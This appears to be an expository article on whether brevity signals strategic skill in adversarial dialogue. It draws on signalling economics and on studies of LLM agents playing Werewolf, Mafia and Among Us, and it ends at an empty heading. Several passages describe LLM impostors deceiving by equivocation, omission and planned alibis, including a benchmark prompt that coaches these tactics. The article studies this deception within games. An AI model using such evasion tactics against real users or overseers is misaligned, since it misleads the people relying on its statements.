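# Concision as a signal of strategic competence in adversarial dialogue between agents

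## What the claim says and how it can be measured

The claim is that concision signals strategic competence in adversarial dialogue, so speakers who say less tend to be better players. Dialogue is adversarial when the speakers' interests conflict at least in part and their words can change the outcome, as in cross-examination, haggling, debate and games of bluff. Strategic competence is the ability to reach one's goal against others who are pursuing theirs, measured separately from how one sounds. A signal is an observable feature that should change an observer's estimate of a hidden quality because the two occur together.

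The speakers may be people or AI systems. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text, and an LLM agent is an LLM set up to act over many steps by sending messages and choosing moves. Researchers often study these agents in social deduction games, in which a hidden minority deceives a majority that tries to expose it. In Among Us, for example, the crew of a spaceship does repairs while an impostor secretly kills them one by one. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to throw out.

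Suppose the body is in the Electrical room, and the others ask a player called Red to account for the last few minutes. Red could answer in eight words: "In Storage with Blue, doing the fuel task." Red could also answer in eighty: "Okay, so I get why everyone is asking me, and that is completely fair, because I would be asking too. Basically, what happened is that I was in Storage with Blue, and the two of us were there doing the fuel task, which, as you all know, takes a while. After that I was on my own, and I walked through Electrical to get to the reactor. That is honestly the whole story, and I really do hope it helps."

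The eight-word answer is crisper. It also leaves out the walk past the body.

### Brevity, concision and omission

Red could instead say, in fifteen words, "In Storage with Blue, doing the fuel task, then alone through Electrical to the reactor." The group learns as much about Red's movements from this as from the eighty words.

Brevity means using few words, whatever they contain, and both of the shorter answers are brief. Concision means using few words for the content conveyed, so that cutting more would lose something the listener needs. Only the fifteen-word answer is concise. The eight-word answer saves its last seven words by omission, leaving out something the listener would need for a sound decision. William Strunk made the same distinction for writers in 1918, in advice that *Lucidity, Simplicity, Directness* reprints. He wrote that concise prose may keep its detail and its long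 sentences, provided "that every word tell".

Witnesses also omit information in court. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, analysed cross-examinations from three American trials. In one, a prosecutor asked Richard Ofshe, a defence expert on police coercion, how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe replied, "No state has ever refused to accept me as an expert." Only when the prosecutor asked about the courts again did he mention a case in which a line of testimony that relied on his had failed.

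The philosopher Paul Grice, who described the rules people follow in cooperative talk, put brevity and informativeness in separate categories. "Be brief," as Davies (2000) words it, falls under Manner, along with avoiding obscurity and ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists two rules under Quantity, which are to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more informative than that. Ofshe's first reply was brief but not informative enough. Zheng and colleagues add that speakers with opposed goals may follow Grice's rules, or seem to, because it makes them credible. They also note that nobody can judge whether a speaker has given enough information without knowing what the speaker knows. An observer can count Red's words from the transcript, but must know where Red went to spot the omission.

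This limits what an automatic measure can do. *ConCISE* (2025) defines an answer as concise if no word can be removed without harming its meaning, and estimates this partly by having a language model remove every word it can. Red's eighty-word answer would shrink a great deal, while the fifteen-word and eight-word answers would hardly shrink at all. Because the method compares an answer only with shorter versions of itself, it can't detect missing content. The scoring rubric in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) addresses this by scoring coverage separately from wordiness, and explicitly warns that a short reply can be empty.

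It is also not always obvious which words are padding. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) classified about 18% of the content of LLM answers to ordinary questions as irrelevant and about 5% as conversational filler. Another 21% was additional information and 11.5% was explanation. A reader who wants only the answer could do without both, but a group deciding whether to throw Red out may want the explanation most of all.

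### Three different claims

The claim that concision signals skill can mean three things. The first is that short messages cause success, so an agent would survive more votes if it shortened its answers. The second is that competent agents tend to write short messages, but the brevity isn't what makes them succeed. Strong chess players may similarly tend to move quickly, but telling a weak player to hurry would not help. The third is that observers believe short messages show competence, which can be true even where that belief is wrong.

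These claims call for different evidence and justify different actions. Only the causal claim is a reason to tell an agent to write less, and testing it means changing the length of a message and observing the effect. If competent agents merely happen to be terse, an observer can still use length to guess at skill, at least until weak agents learn to write less. Testing that correlation requires a record of how well each agent plays. A researcher who wants to learn what observers believe has to ask them or watch how they vote. The claims can also reinforce one another, since an audience that takes short answers for honest ones will reward short answers.

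Some of the observers are models. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. A reward model learns from preference judgments to give scores, which developers use to train another model. Either may have a length bias, a tendency to favour longer or shorter text when quality is the same, so a judge's high score for a terse agent cannot replace a measure of how well the agent plays.

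Game results are a better measure of strategic competence, though an imperfect one. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 31,000 games of Werewolf between LLMs. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, who kill a villager each night, and by day everyone talks and votes to expel a suspect. Players win or lose as a team, so a raw win rate mixes a model's skill with the luck of its role. The researchers therefore estimated each model's contribution in each role separately. Even then, a rating applies only to the game it came from. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came top at Werewolf and standard chess but lost money at poker. A link between terseness and skill at Werewolf might likewise not hold in other games.

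### What to count

Different measures of length can rank the same players differently. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, put one LLM agent into each of 21 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, with human players. The agent averaged 10.67 words per message and the humans 4.19, but the agent sent slightly fewer messages in each daytime phase, 4.28 against 4.54. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 46 words per phase for the agent and 19 for a human, so the agent wrote more than twice as much in slightly fewer messages. The message counts were similar partly because the designers' instructions encouraged the agent to speak up when it had sent less than its share of messages and to hold back when it had sent more. The agent won about as often as the humans did.

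Studies of LLMs often measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A token total can include text that no other player sees. The Werewolf agents in *Game Arena* write private reasoning alongside their moves, and *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a private scratchpad. An agent might write a page of plans and then say five words, so its opponents would find it terse despite its high token total. A study of how an agent's words affect listeners should therefore count only its public words.

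A limit on message length can distort measurements in any of these units. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,404 speeches by LLMs from a Chinese Werewolf platform that cuts speeches off at 240 characters. More than a fifth of them (1,199) ran to at least 235 characters, so their recorded length may reflect the cut-off more than the speaker.

### How to read a correlation

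Most evidence about length and winning comes as a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two quantities rise together along a straight line, at −1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the share of the variance, or spread, in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains, so a correlation of 0.5 explains 25%. *Among Them* (Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of −0.07 between output tokens and winning in an Among Us tournament, which explains about half of 1%. With enough games, a correlation that small can still be statistically significant, because significance is evidence that a relation is not zero, not that it is large.

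The researcher's choice of comparison also matters. The win rates below are invented. Each row is one model, and the columns split its games by whether it wrote more or less than it usually does.

| Model | Games with shorter messages than usual | Games with longer messages than usual |
|---|---|---|
| Terse model, 20 words on average | 55% won | 65% won |
| Wordy model, 60 words on average | 35% won | 45% won |

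The terser model wins more, but among messages by the same model, longer ones go with better results in both rows. Someone choosing a model to play for them would do better with the terser one, but telling it to be even terser would make it play worse if the extra words are what helps. A correlation across all the games combines these two relations into one number.

### Where false correlations come from

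A player's role is the most obvious source of confounding because it affects what they have to talk about. A Seer, the villager who secretly learns one player's allegiance each night, has results to report that an ordinary villager doesn't. Cui and colleagues call this a role-topic confound, and compare only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers to reduce it. Their text classifiers distinguished villagers with special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, even though both are on the same side.

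Role also affects who wins. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had a single model play all eight seats under standard rules, the villagers' side won 73.4% of games. In *WOLF*, the wolves won 70 of 100 games. If villagers were the wordier side in both settings, wordiness would correlate with winning in the first and losing in the second, even if all players were equally skilled.

Total words per game is a biased measure because players who survive longer have more days on which to talk. Eckhaus and colleagues also found that the remaining players send more messages per day as others leave. Survivors will therefore have higher totals even if talking did not help them survive. Words per message avoids most of this bias.

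Differences between models can make concision look more or less helpful than it is. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* found that older models such as GPT-3.5 kept closer to the minimal answer, while newer ones added more information and explanation. If the newer models also play better, wordiness will appear to help. Cui and colleagues account for differences between their twelve models by giving each its own baseline, and a study of length needs the same adjustment.

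Reverse causation is harder to remove. In the Mafia games of Eckhaus and colleagues, the player whom the group voted out was most often the one who had sent the most messages in that phase. Talking more may draw suspicion, but accused players also talk more because they have to answer. Some systems build in this second effect. The Werewolf agent in *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) always speaks when the others expect a reply from it, and in *WOLF*, ties for the next turn tend to go to players whom the last speaker mentioned. It would help to count only the words that come before the first accusation. Fixed turns like those in *Game Arena* would also help, though they equalise the number of speeches and not their length.

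The surest way to separate the effect of wording from that of content is a content-preserving rewrite, which changes a message's wording but keeps its claims, reasons and requests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, used a version of Werewolf that stores each message both as a structured record of the move and as the sentence the other players read. They rewrote only the sentence, checked that the target, action and reasons were unchanged, and replayed the game day from a saved point. They also replayed days without rewriting anything, and 14 to 16% of votes still changed because the model's responses vary between runs. Without that control, a researcher who shortened one message and saw a vote change would have little evidence that the shortening caused it.

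Li and colleagues varied vocabulary and politeness, not length. Neither changed how far the other agents trusted the speaker, and no effect on votes survived correction for the number of tests. The same method would work for length, with Red's fifteen words and eighty words as two wordings of one record, but shortening a message could easily remove some of its content, and the experiment would then be testing omission as well as concision. When the rewriter had to make messages blunter, 11% failed the checks twice, mostly because a reason had been left out. Two researchers who read a sample of the politeness rewrites agreed well on how polite each one was, but little more than chance would produce on whether it had kept its meaning (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

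## When brevity can carry information about skill

A record of games may show that concise players win more often, but the pattern may not last once players learn that others are watching for it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly using job applicants and salesmen as examples. Their models describe when a listener can learn something from how a speaker chooses to behave.

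### Signals that the unskilled cannot afford

An employer usually cannot tell how productive an applicant will be before hiring them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what the employer could learn from an applicant's observable characteristics. He used "indices" for characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age, and "signals" for those they can change at a cost, such as education, even if the employer learns nothing from them.

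Education separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the less productive ones more. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and it makes nobody better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied that long would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but would get 1 without studying. A more productive applicant would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. Only the more productive applicants study, so each round of hiring confirms the employer's rule. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would work.

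If education costs all applicants the same, they all make the same choice about whether to get it. Employers may still require it. If employers assume that applicants without it are the least productive, and it is cheap enough, everyone gets it. Spence described the result as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

### What brevity costs

Speakers can change the length of their messages, so brevity has to meet the same condition, and it fails because saying little takes no skill. A player who has no idea what is going on can write "Not me" as easily as an expert can.

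Compressing a case is harder than saying little. A player who has thirty words to account for five minutes, answer two accusations and name a suspect must work out which facts the others need and which they can infer. Someone who understands the game poorly will find this more difficult or will leave out something important. Unlike brevity alone, concision can therefore meet Spence's condition.

Listeners may be unable to tell a concise answer from one that leaves out something important. A voter who doesn't know that Red walked past the body will find the eight-word answer as concise as the fifteen-word one. A teacher who has read the book can tell a good summary from a thin one, but players trying to find out what happened seldom have that kind of knowledge.

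Observers who can judge the content also need the signal less. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to firms that differ in how well they can assess workers directly. Some able workers then skip education, and the better-informed firms hire them anyway. A competent agent judged by an expert might likewise have no reason to keep its messages short.

A word limit would force everyone to compress, but it has to be set at a length that separates skilled speakers from unskilled ones. Spence showed that a difference in the cost of education between applicants is not enough by itself to separate them. If applicants could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit would cost too little to separate them, and three would cost too much even for the productive applicants. Similarly, anyone can meet a limit of 300 words, and a limit of five makes even a skilled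 speaker drop something important.

It is also unclear which skill concision would reveal. Spence noted that a feature can be informative for some jobs but not others, since its cost may correlate with one ability and not another. An agent may compress arguments easily because it edits well, even if it bluffs poorly.

### Talk that costs nothing

Most of what players say to one another is cheap talk, which means that it binds nobody and that sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, where the action affects both. In every equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

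Suppose a contractor knows how many days a job will take. The client has to book the site and thinks any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The client wants to book the true number of days, the contractor wants ten more, and each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the days booked and the days they wanted. If the client believed the contractor's exact figures, the contractor would add ten days to each. The client would learn to subtract ten, and the contractor would then add more.

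Vaguer statements avoid this. Suppose the contractor says "short" for jobs under 30 days and "long" for all others, and the client books the middle of the range, 15 or 65 days. A contractor with a 30-day job would like 40 days, which is 25 away from either booking, so has no preference between the words. With a shorter job the contractor prefers "short", and with a longer one "long", so the client can believe both words. If the contractor wanted 25 extra days or more, no dividing line would make both words believable, and the client would do best to ignore the message.

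Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that the best available equilibrium is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. This result doesn't depend on the number of words used. The client would learn the same thing whether the contractor took one word or a page to say "long". A vague answer is evidence of a conflict of interest, and clever and dull contractors with the same interests would both give it.

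People do not follow Sobel and Crawford's theory closely. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which human senders revealed more than the theory predicts. In other experiments, receivers gave biased messages too much weight or discounted them too heavily. A real listener may therefore learn more from talk than the receiver in the theory would, or may just be easier to fool.

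### When silence counts as bad news

In other models, speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the listener can check what they say. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may label the box with any true statement or leave it unlabelled. A seller with a full box will say so, since buyers pay more for it. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 has a reason to say so too, and so on down. In the end buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty, and that "at least six apples" means exactly six. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and chooses which to report. The buyer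 assumes that any missing fact is unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than to report them all.

Where unravelling works, speakers look worse for leaving things out, but not for covering everything in few words. In Richard Ofshe's cross-examination, a listener who assumed the worst about omissions, as Grossman's buyers do, would have suspected a problem in the courts as soon as Ofshe answered only about the states.

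Unravelling depends on several assumptions that bluffing games tend to violate. Listeners must be able to check what the speaker says, but an Among Us player can lie about having been in Storage. Grossman also assumed that communication takes almost no time or effort, and noted how much this leaves out. A doctor explaining a contribution to ulcer research might first have to teach the patient four years of medicine. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is quicker to say, but the patient can't verify it, mainly because it lacks detail. This is a serious problem for the idea that brevity shows quality, since the details that lengthen a claim are often the ones that let listeners check it.

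The listener must also know that the speaker has something to withhold. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A group of players can't verify this, and a player who saw nothing will be as quiet as one who is hiding what they saw. The salesman also always gains by making the product look better, whereas a Seer in Werewolf may withhold excellent news from the village because the wolves are listening too.

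Milgrom worked out what happens when the listener can take in only some of the facts. Suppose a salesman has ten test results and the buyer can absorb three. In Milgrom's equilibrium, the salesman reports the best three, and the buyer assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the worst of those. If the salesman reports only two, the buyer assumes the worst about all eight missing results. Omission is therefore suspicious only when the salesman reports fewer results than the buyer can absorb. Similarly, on the Werewolf platform with the 240-character limit, a player who stops at 60 characters can't blame the limit for what is missing, as a player who fills the space can.

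### Grice's maxim of quantity without cooperation

Listeners in ordinary conversation also learn from what a speaker leaves out, because they expect the speaker to follow Grice's maxim of quantity and say as much as is needed. If a colleague who has seen all the results says that some tests passed, the listener infers that some failed, because a helpful colleague would otherwise have said "all". This inference relies on the colleague trying to help.

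When the speaker may be an opponent, the same words can support the opposite conclusion. A listener who thought Ofshe was cooperating would take the answer about states to mean that there was nothing else to report, while one who thought Ofshe was protecting a reputation would infer that there was. Zheng and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a lawyer asked a flight attendant whether she had falsified an incident report. She replied that a colleague had once corrected one. A listener who assumed she was cooperating would take this as a denial. A more suspicious listener would notice that she had not denied anything, and would count the answer as only a partial, temporary gain for her, since later testimony could contradict the impression it gave.

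Zheng and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about the exchange. It correctly identified the answer as uncooperative but judged that it hurt her case. Among the models they tested, larger ones generally came closer to human judgments of such moves, while those with extra training in reasoning often did worse. An LLM listener may therefore detect that a short answer leaves something out but misjudge who benefits from the omission.

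### How much a brief message should change an estimate

Brevity could still be useful evidence if competent agents happened to write briefly more often than others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose that 30% of agents are competent, and that 60% of the competent agents and 45% of the others write briefly. Out of 1,000 agents, 300 are competent and 180 of those write briefly. Of the 700 others, 315 do. An observer who sees a brief message is therefore looking at one of 495 agents, of whom 180 are competent:

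P(competent | brief) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 0.18 / 0.495 ≈ 36%

After a brief message, the observer's estimate that the agent is competent rises from 30% to about 36%. A long message would lower it to about 24%. In this invented example, competent agents write briefly more often than the others by fifteen percentage points, which is not a small gap, yet the odds are still nearly two to one that the brief agent is not competent. A brief message would make competence as likely as not if only about 26% of the other agents wrote briefly.

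More messages from the same agent may not help much, because a terse agent writes briefly out of habit. Once the first message has revealed that habit, later ones add almost nothing. Five brief messages in a row would raise the estimate to about 64% if each were independent evidence.

This assumes that the weaker agents don't change how they write. If observers start to trust brief agents more, the weaker agents gain by shortening their messages. Once 60% of them write briefly, the brief agents include 420 weaker ones and 180 competent ones, so the chance that a brief agent is competent returns to 30%. If 75% of the weaker agents write briefly, that chance falls to about 26%, and a brief message becomes slight evidence against competence.

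Language models can imitate concision particularly easily because a one-line prompt can make them brief. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had four small models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They chose small models partly because these tend to be less strategically sophisticated than larger ones. The models exchanged one-sentence messages before each move, but the instructions set that length, so it was not evidence of skill.

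Developers can cause this imitation without intending to, by training models on scores that favour a style until the style is no longer informative about skill. People can also learn the style, and Zheng and colleagues caution that trial preparation may have affected how concise their witnesses were.

In Spence's terms, brevity would be an index rather than a signal if agents couldn't change the length of their messages. It could then correlate with skill for as long as the underlying cause lasted. Something close to this may hold when an observer compares agents that run under the same prompt and gain nothing from sounding terse. The observer would still have to check whether the more competent agents are briefer, and rewarding brevity would give the other agents a reason to copy it.

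### Two tests on language models

In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested how well Grice's maxims predict whether language models succeed in a cooperative task. Three models acted as directors, and each could see one side of a Lego structure. A fourth, the builder, had to reconstruct it from their instructions. All four had the same goal, so no director could gain by hiding anything.

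The researchers gave a formula for how fully a listener can recover what a speaker means. It divides the number of facts an instruction conveys correctly by the number it either conveys or should have conveyed. An instruction that gives two of four missing facts scores 2/4. One that gives all four, but is so padded that the listener could also read four unsupported claims into it, scores 4/8. Omission and padding lower the score equally here, so the formula is a fair description of concision and explains why length alone might predict little.

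In the experiment, the length of the directors' instructions predicted little about how correct the builder's moves were. VanderHoeven and colleagues scored each move from 0 to 6 for correctness and compared the scores with instruction length. The pooled rank correlation, which is like *r* but compares orderings, was −0.008 with either builder, GPT-4.1-mini or the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers report that longer instructions made the weaker builder do worse (p ≈ 0.007) but not the stronger one (p ≈ 0.428). However, in the pooled figures, the weaker builder's moves failed slightly less often after longer instructions (−0.074).

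This is weaker evidence against a length effect than it may seem. Accurate instructions should matter a great deal in such a task, yet the pooled correlation between accuracy and correctness was only 0.06 to 0.07. The teams also made little progress, so there was less success for any measure to predict. And the researchers rescaled length within each director model, so the pooled correlation compares a model's shorter messages with its own longer ones, not terse models with wordy ones.

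The raw lengths suggest that brevity would separate the models poorly. With GPT-5.4-mini as the builder, instructions from GPT-5.4-mini directors ran from 15 to 44 words. Those from Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, ran from 11 to 41, and those from the newer Qwen3.5-9B ran from 8 to 564.

Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small models play ten rounds of one of four games in which interests can conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half the runs, the models exchanged one-sentence messages before each move. Messages cut the average rate at which players switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and average payoffs also rose.

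To test whether the content of the messages was responsible, Lorè and colleagues took recorded games, replaced the latest message with unrelated dummy text, and calculated how likely the model would be to switch. The table gives the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means more switching.

| Model | Partner's real message | Dummy text | Dummy text presented as the partner's message |
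|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

Falcon's play became steadier by about the same amount whether it read a real message or text irrelevant to the game. Irrelevant text gave Qwen more than half of the benefit. Content mattered when the models thought the text came from their partner, because dummy text presented that way made all four of them switch more than a real message did. So a message can change what an LLM opponent does without informing it of anything, and when an agent's short messages get results, some of those results may come from the presence of text rather than its content.

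The experiment cannot show whether shorter messages work better, because every real message was one sentence long. Its outcome doesn't measure strategic competence either. A player that repeats a bad move ten times counts as perfectly stable, and the higher payoffs came largely from both players settling on the same cooperative action, not from one outplaying the other.

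## What words cost a player with something to hide

In games of bluff, saying little gives other players fewer claims to check, whether or not it makes the speaker look clever. Suppose Red is the impostor and killed someone in Electrical. When Red tells the group "In Storage with Blue, doing the fuel task," the answer commits Red to a place, a companion and a task. Blue knows when the two of them parted, and anyone who walked past Storage knows who was in it. Red's next answer has to fit the first, and both have to fit what the others saw. A player who notices a contradiction can point it out and give the group a reason to vote for Red.

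Honest players also make mistakes, but they only have to remember what happened. A liar has to invent events that fit what other players observed, which the liar may not know. Suppose each of a liar's checkable claims has a 5% chance of contradicting something another player knows, and each of an honest player's has a 1% chance. After three claims, a liar has a 14% chance of at least one contradiction, compared with 3% for an honest player. After ten claims, the chances are 40% and 10%.

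The risk in this example depends on the number of claims, not words. Red's eighty-word answer made the same claims about Red's movements as the fifteen-word one, so the extra words gave the other players nothing more to check. A competent liar should therefore make few checkable claims but needn't be brief, because it is easy to talk at length without committing to anything.

LLM impostors seem to equivocate far more often than they lie outright. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2 and had another model, Gemini, classify the deceptive utterances. Gemini labelled 91.2% of them equivocation, meaning vague language that misleads without being false. It labelled 2.2% outright falsehoods and 0.7% concealment, though the last figure may be too low because omissions are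 hard to spot from the words alone. One of the paper's examples of equivocation, "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," uses twelve words and commits the speaker to almost nothing. Its example of a false alibi, "I was in Medbay the whole time," uses seven.

Vagueness had no clear benefit for the impostors, since the amount of each kind of deception didn't predict who won. Equivocation rose with the number of players the group ejected (*r* = 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more utterances of every kind.

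Liars may also expose themselves by explaining too much. Cui and colleagues asked three people who knew Werewolf to rate 392 speeches without telling them the speakers' roles. On a scale from 0 to 3 for disproportionate defensive explanation, ordinary wolves scored 0.42 higher than ordinary villagers, the largest gap among the six traits in the study. The comparison adjusts for the model and the length of the speech, so the raters were apparently responding to something other than word count. The adjustment for length is imperfect, however, because the platform limits speeches to 240 characters. A simple count of defensive words showed no difference between the two roles.

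### Why silence is suspicious too

A player could avoid contradictions by saying nothing, but the others may find the silence suspicious. *QUACK* (2026) tests agents in a game similar to Among Us. It instructs impostors to walk a plausible route that they can describe later, to mix true information with omissions, and to speak up when suspected, because "Silence when accused = death". In *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of games for testing LLMs, one model wrote in its strategy notes that inconsistency exposes a liar and that silence "invites suspicion".

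Innocent players come under the same pressure. *The Werewolf Among Us* (Jonnalagadda and Jones, 2025) reprints a speech from a game between copies of GPT-4o mini. In it, a villager called Jacob responds to the others' concerns about his silence, then proposes that the group look more closely at two other quiet players.

How much a listener can learn from a player's omissions depends on what everyone else says. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) analysed 7,416 games of Mafia between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, in groups of 8 to 100. In the open-discussion version, each player simultaneously wrote a public statement of up to 80 words and then voted. After each game, the agents rewrote their private strategy notes and carried them into the next game.

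In the first games, before the agents had any notes, 91% of the citizens' opening statements included an explicit claim to be a citizen, but only 30% of the mafia's did. At those rates, in a game with 13 citizens and 3 mafia, about 1.2 citizens and 2.1 mafia would leave the claim out. A player who left it out would have about a 64% chance of being mafia, compared with 19% for a player picked at random. Across 23 first games, the group voted out a mafia member on the first day 13 times, compared with about 4 expected from random voting. Huang and Xiao estimate that the missing claim accounted for about 40% of the difference in how the group treated mafia and citizens.

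The clue soon disappeared because citizens mostly stopped making the claim, not because the mafia learned to imitate them. The share of citizens making it had fallen to 21% by the second and third games and later settled at 13%. At that rate, about 11 of the 13 citizens in the example would leave the claim out, and a player who did so would have only a 21% chance of being mafia. When mafia did claim to be citizens, the group voted them out that day 1.79 times as often as expected. This estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.01 to 2.68) because such claims appeared in only 60 of nearly 28,000 mafia statements.

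The claim "I am a citizen" takes four words, so even a very short message can include it. The first-day voters were noticing an omission, which a measure of message length would probably have missed.

### Who gains when nobody talks

The hidden minority gains when everyone is silent, although a single silent player may look suspicious. *SocialGym* replayed 270 games of Werewolf with the same models, seats and roles but without discussion. The wolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%, and the win rate of villagers played by GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 30%. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage a team's missions, removing discussion helped the spies less, raising their win rate from 59% to 70%. Resistance players could still learn from the teams that others proposed, how they voted and which missions failed.

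Huang and Xiao's games show the same pattern. In all nine combinations of group size and number of mafia that they compared, citizens were better at finding mafia with open discussion than in silence. With 46 players, 5 of them mafia, the citizens won 70% of games with discussion and 29% without it. But more talk did not always help. Groups of 70 in which each agent read eight statements a day found mafia less accurately than silent groups of the same size.

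Part of the benefit of discussion might come from the extra thinking agents do when they write. *SocialGym* tested this by letting players reason privately instead of talking. The wolves still won 69% of games, close to the 73% they won with no discussion, so the villagers evidently needed to hear from one another.

However, some players on the majority's side don't gain by speaking. In Huang and Xiao's discussion games, once citizens had declared themselves, the mafia killed them 1.37 times as often as expected. Some games included a detective, who privately learned one player's role each night. Detectives who announced themselves died the following night in 40 of 46 cases. A quiet player may therefore be hiding something that would help the group.

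*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) simulates a simplified game of Werewolf to show how much the Seer's information can be worth. The villagers won 1.2% of games when nobody exchanged information, and every game when the Seer announced each wolf it found and the villagers always believed it. In actual play, the Seer has to decide whether the others will believe it and whether sharing the information is worth the risk of dying that night.

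### Words and wins in an Among Us tournament

Idziejczak and colleagues tested directly whether players who write more lose more often, which none of these comparisons did. Eight language models played 640 games modelled on Among Us, with one impostor against four crewmates per game. The correlation of −0.07 between output tokens and winning (p = 0.012) comes from these games and explains only about half of 1% of the variance. The number of persuasive phrases had a stronger negative correlation with winning (−0.237).

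The p-value fits a sample of 1,280, which suggests that each game supplied two observations, one for each side. If so, a side that wrote one standard deviation more than average would win about 46.5% of its games instead of 50%. The usual test assumes independent observations, but one side's win is the other's loss, so the p-value is only approximate.

The model with the most wins was the second most talkative of the eight, so the ranking doesn't support the idea that the best players are terse.

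The correlation is also probably not mainly about talk. Idziejczak and colleagues don't say whether their token count includes the agents' private planning, but arithmetic shows that it must. One model produced 12.8 million tokens. The tournament had 3,200 seats (640 games of five players), so each model filled 400 if they shared the seats equally. That is 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, per player per game. No player says that much in a few meetings, so most of the text was probably invisible to the other players. A negative correlation could then mean that agents who planned at greater length did slightly worse, perhaps because weaker models took longer to reach a decision.

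The players' roles could also have produced a correlation of this size. If the token counts are totals for each side, the crew is the wordier side in nearly every game, because four crewmates will usually write more than one impostor. A correlation of about −0.07 would then appear if impostors won just 53.5% of games, even if length had no effect. If the crew won more often than the impostors, the same problem would hide a harmful effect of length. Comparing impostors only with other impostors would solve this.

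Game length would be a smaller problem if each game supplied both a winner and a loser, because a long game adds text to both sides. Length could still matter in combination with role, because each extra meeting gives four crewmates but only one impostor a turn to speak, so the crew's total text grows faster. Long games may also favour one side.

The correlation with persuasive phrases is larger, explaining about 5.6% of the variance, and harder to dismiss. But reverse causation is a serious concern, because only accused impostors have to plead their case. Persuasive phrases would then correlate with losing even if each one helped a little. To separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of being accused, a study would have to compare players who faced the same accusation and responded differently.

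During the tournament, an impostor called Dave gave away its role by leaking its planning to the other players. This was an extreme case of saying too much, but even a very short message with the same admission would have exposed it. Dave's mistake was failing to keep private text private, and an agent that does this is incompetent however long its messages are on average. If weaker models make this mistake more often and also write more, it will add to the negative correlation.

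### Other tests of length and winning

The eight models in the tournament date from 2024, and current models are much more capable. Among the newer tests, *SocialGym* and the Mafia games with Claude Haiku 4.5 vary whether players can talk but don't relate message length to winning.

Milkowski and Weninger did measure length, though their 2026 study also used a model from 2024. They ran 100 games for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. In each meeting, the survivors spoke in three rounds and then voted. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how the crew's odds of winning changed with each factor when the others were held fixed. Words per utterance and words per discussion both had effects close to zero. Additional impostors greatly reduced the crew's chances, and crews won more often in games with more ejections.

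This analysis handles some confounds better than a single correlation does, because it accounts for the number of players on each side and uses words per utterance, which doesn't automatically rise with the length of the game. However, it measures whether the crew wins when the whole group is wordy, not whether a wordy impostor loses to a terse crew. If long speeches helped both sides equally, the estimate would be zero.

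The regression also holds the number of ejections fixed. Discussion in Among Us affects the result mainly by leading the group to eject someone, so this control excludes much of the effect that words could have. Every player was a copy of the same model, so the study can't show whether terse models beat wordy ones. Mirakhor (2026) covered 21 model families in more than 8,700 games of Among Us.

### Players who speak often

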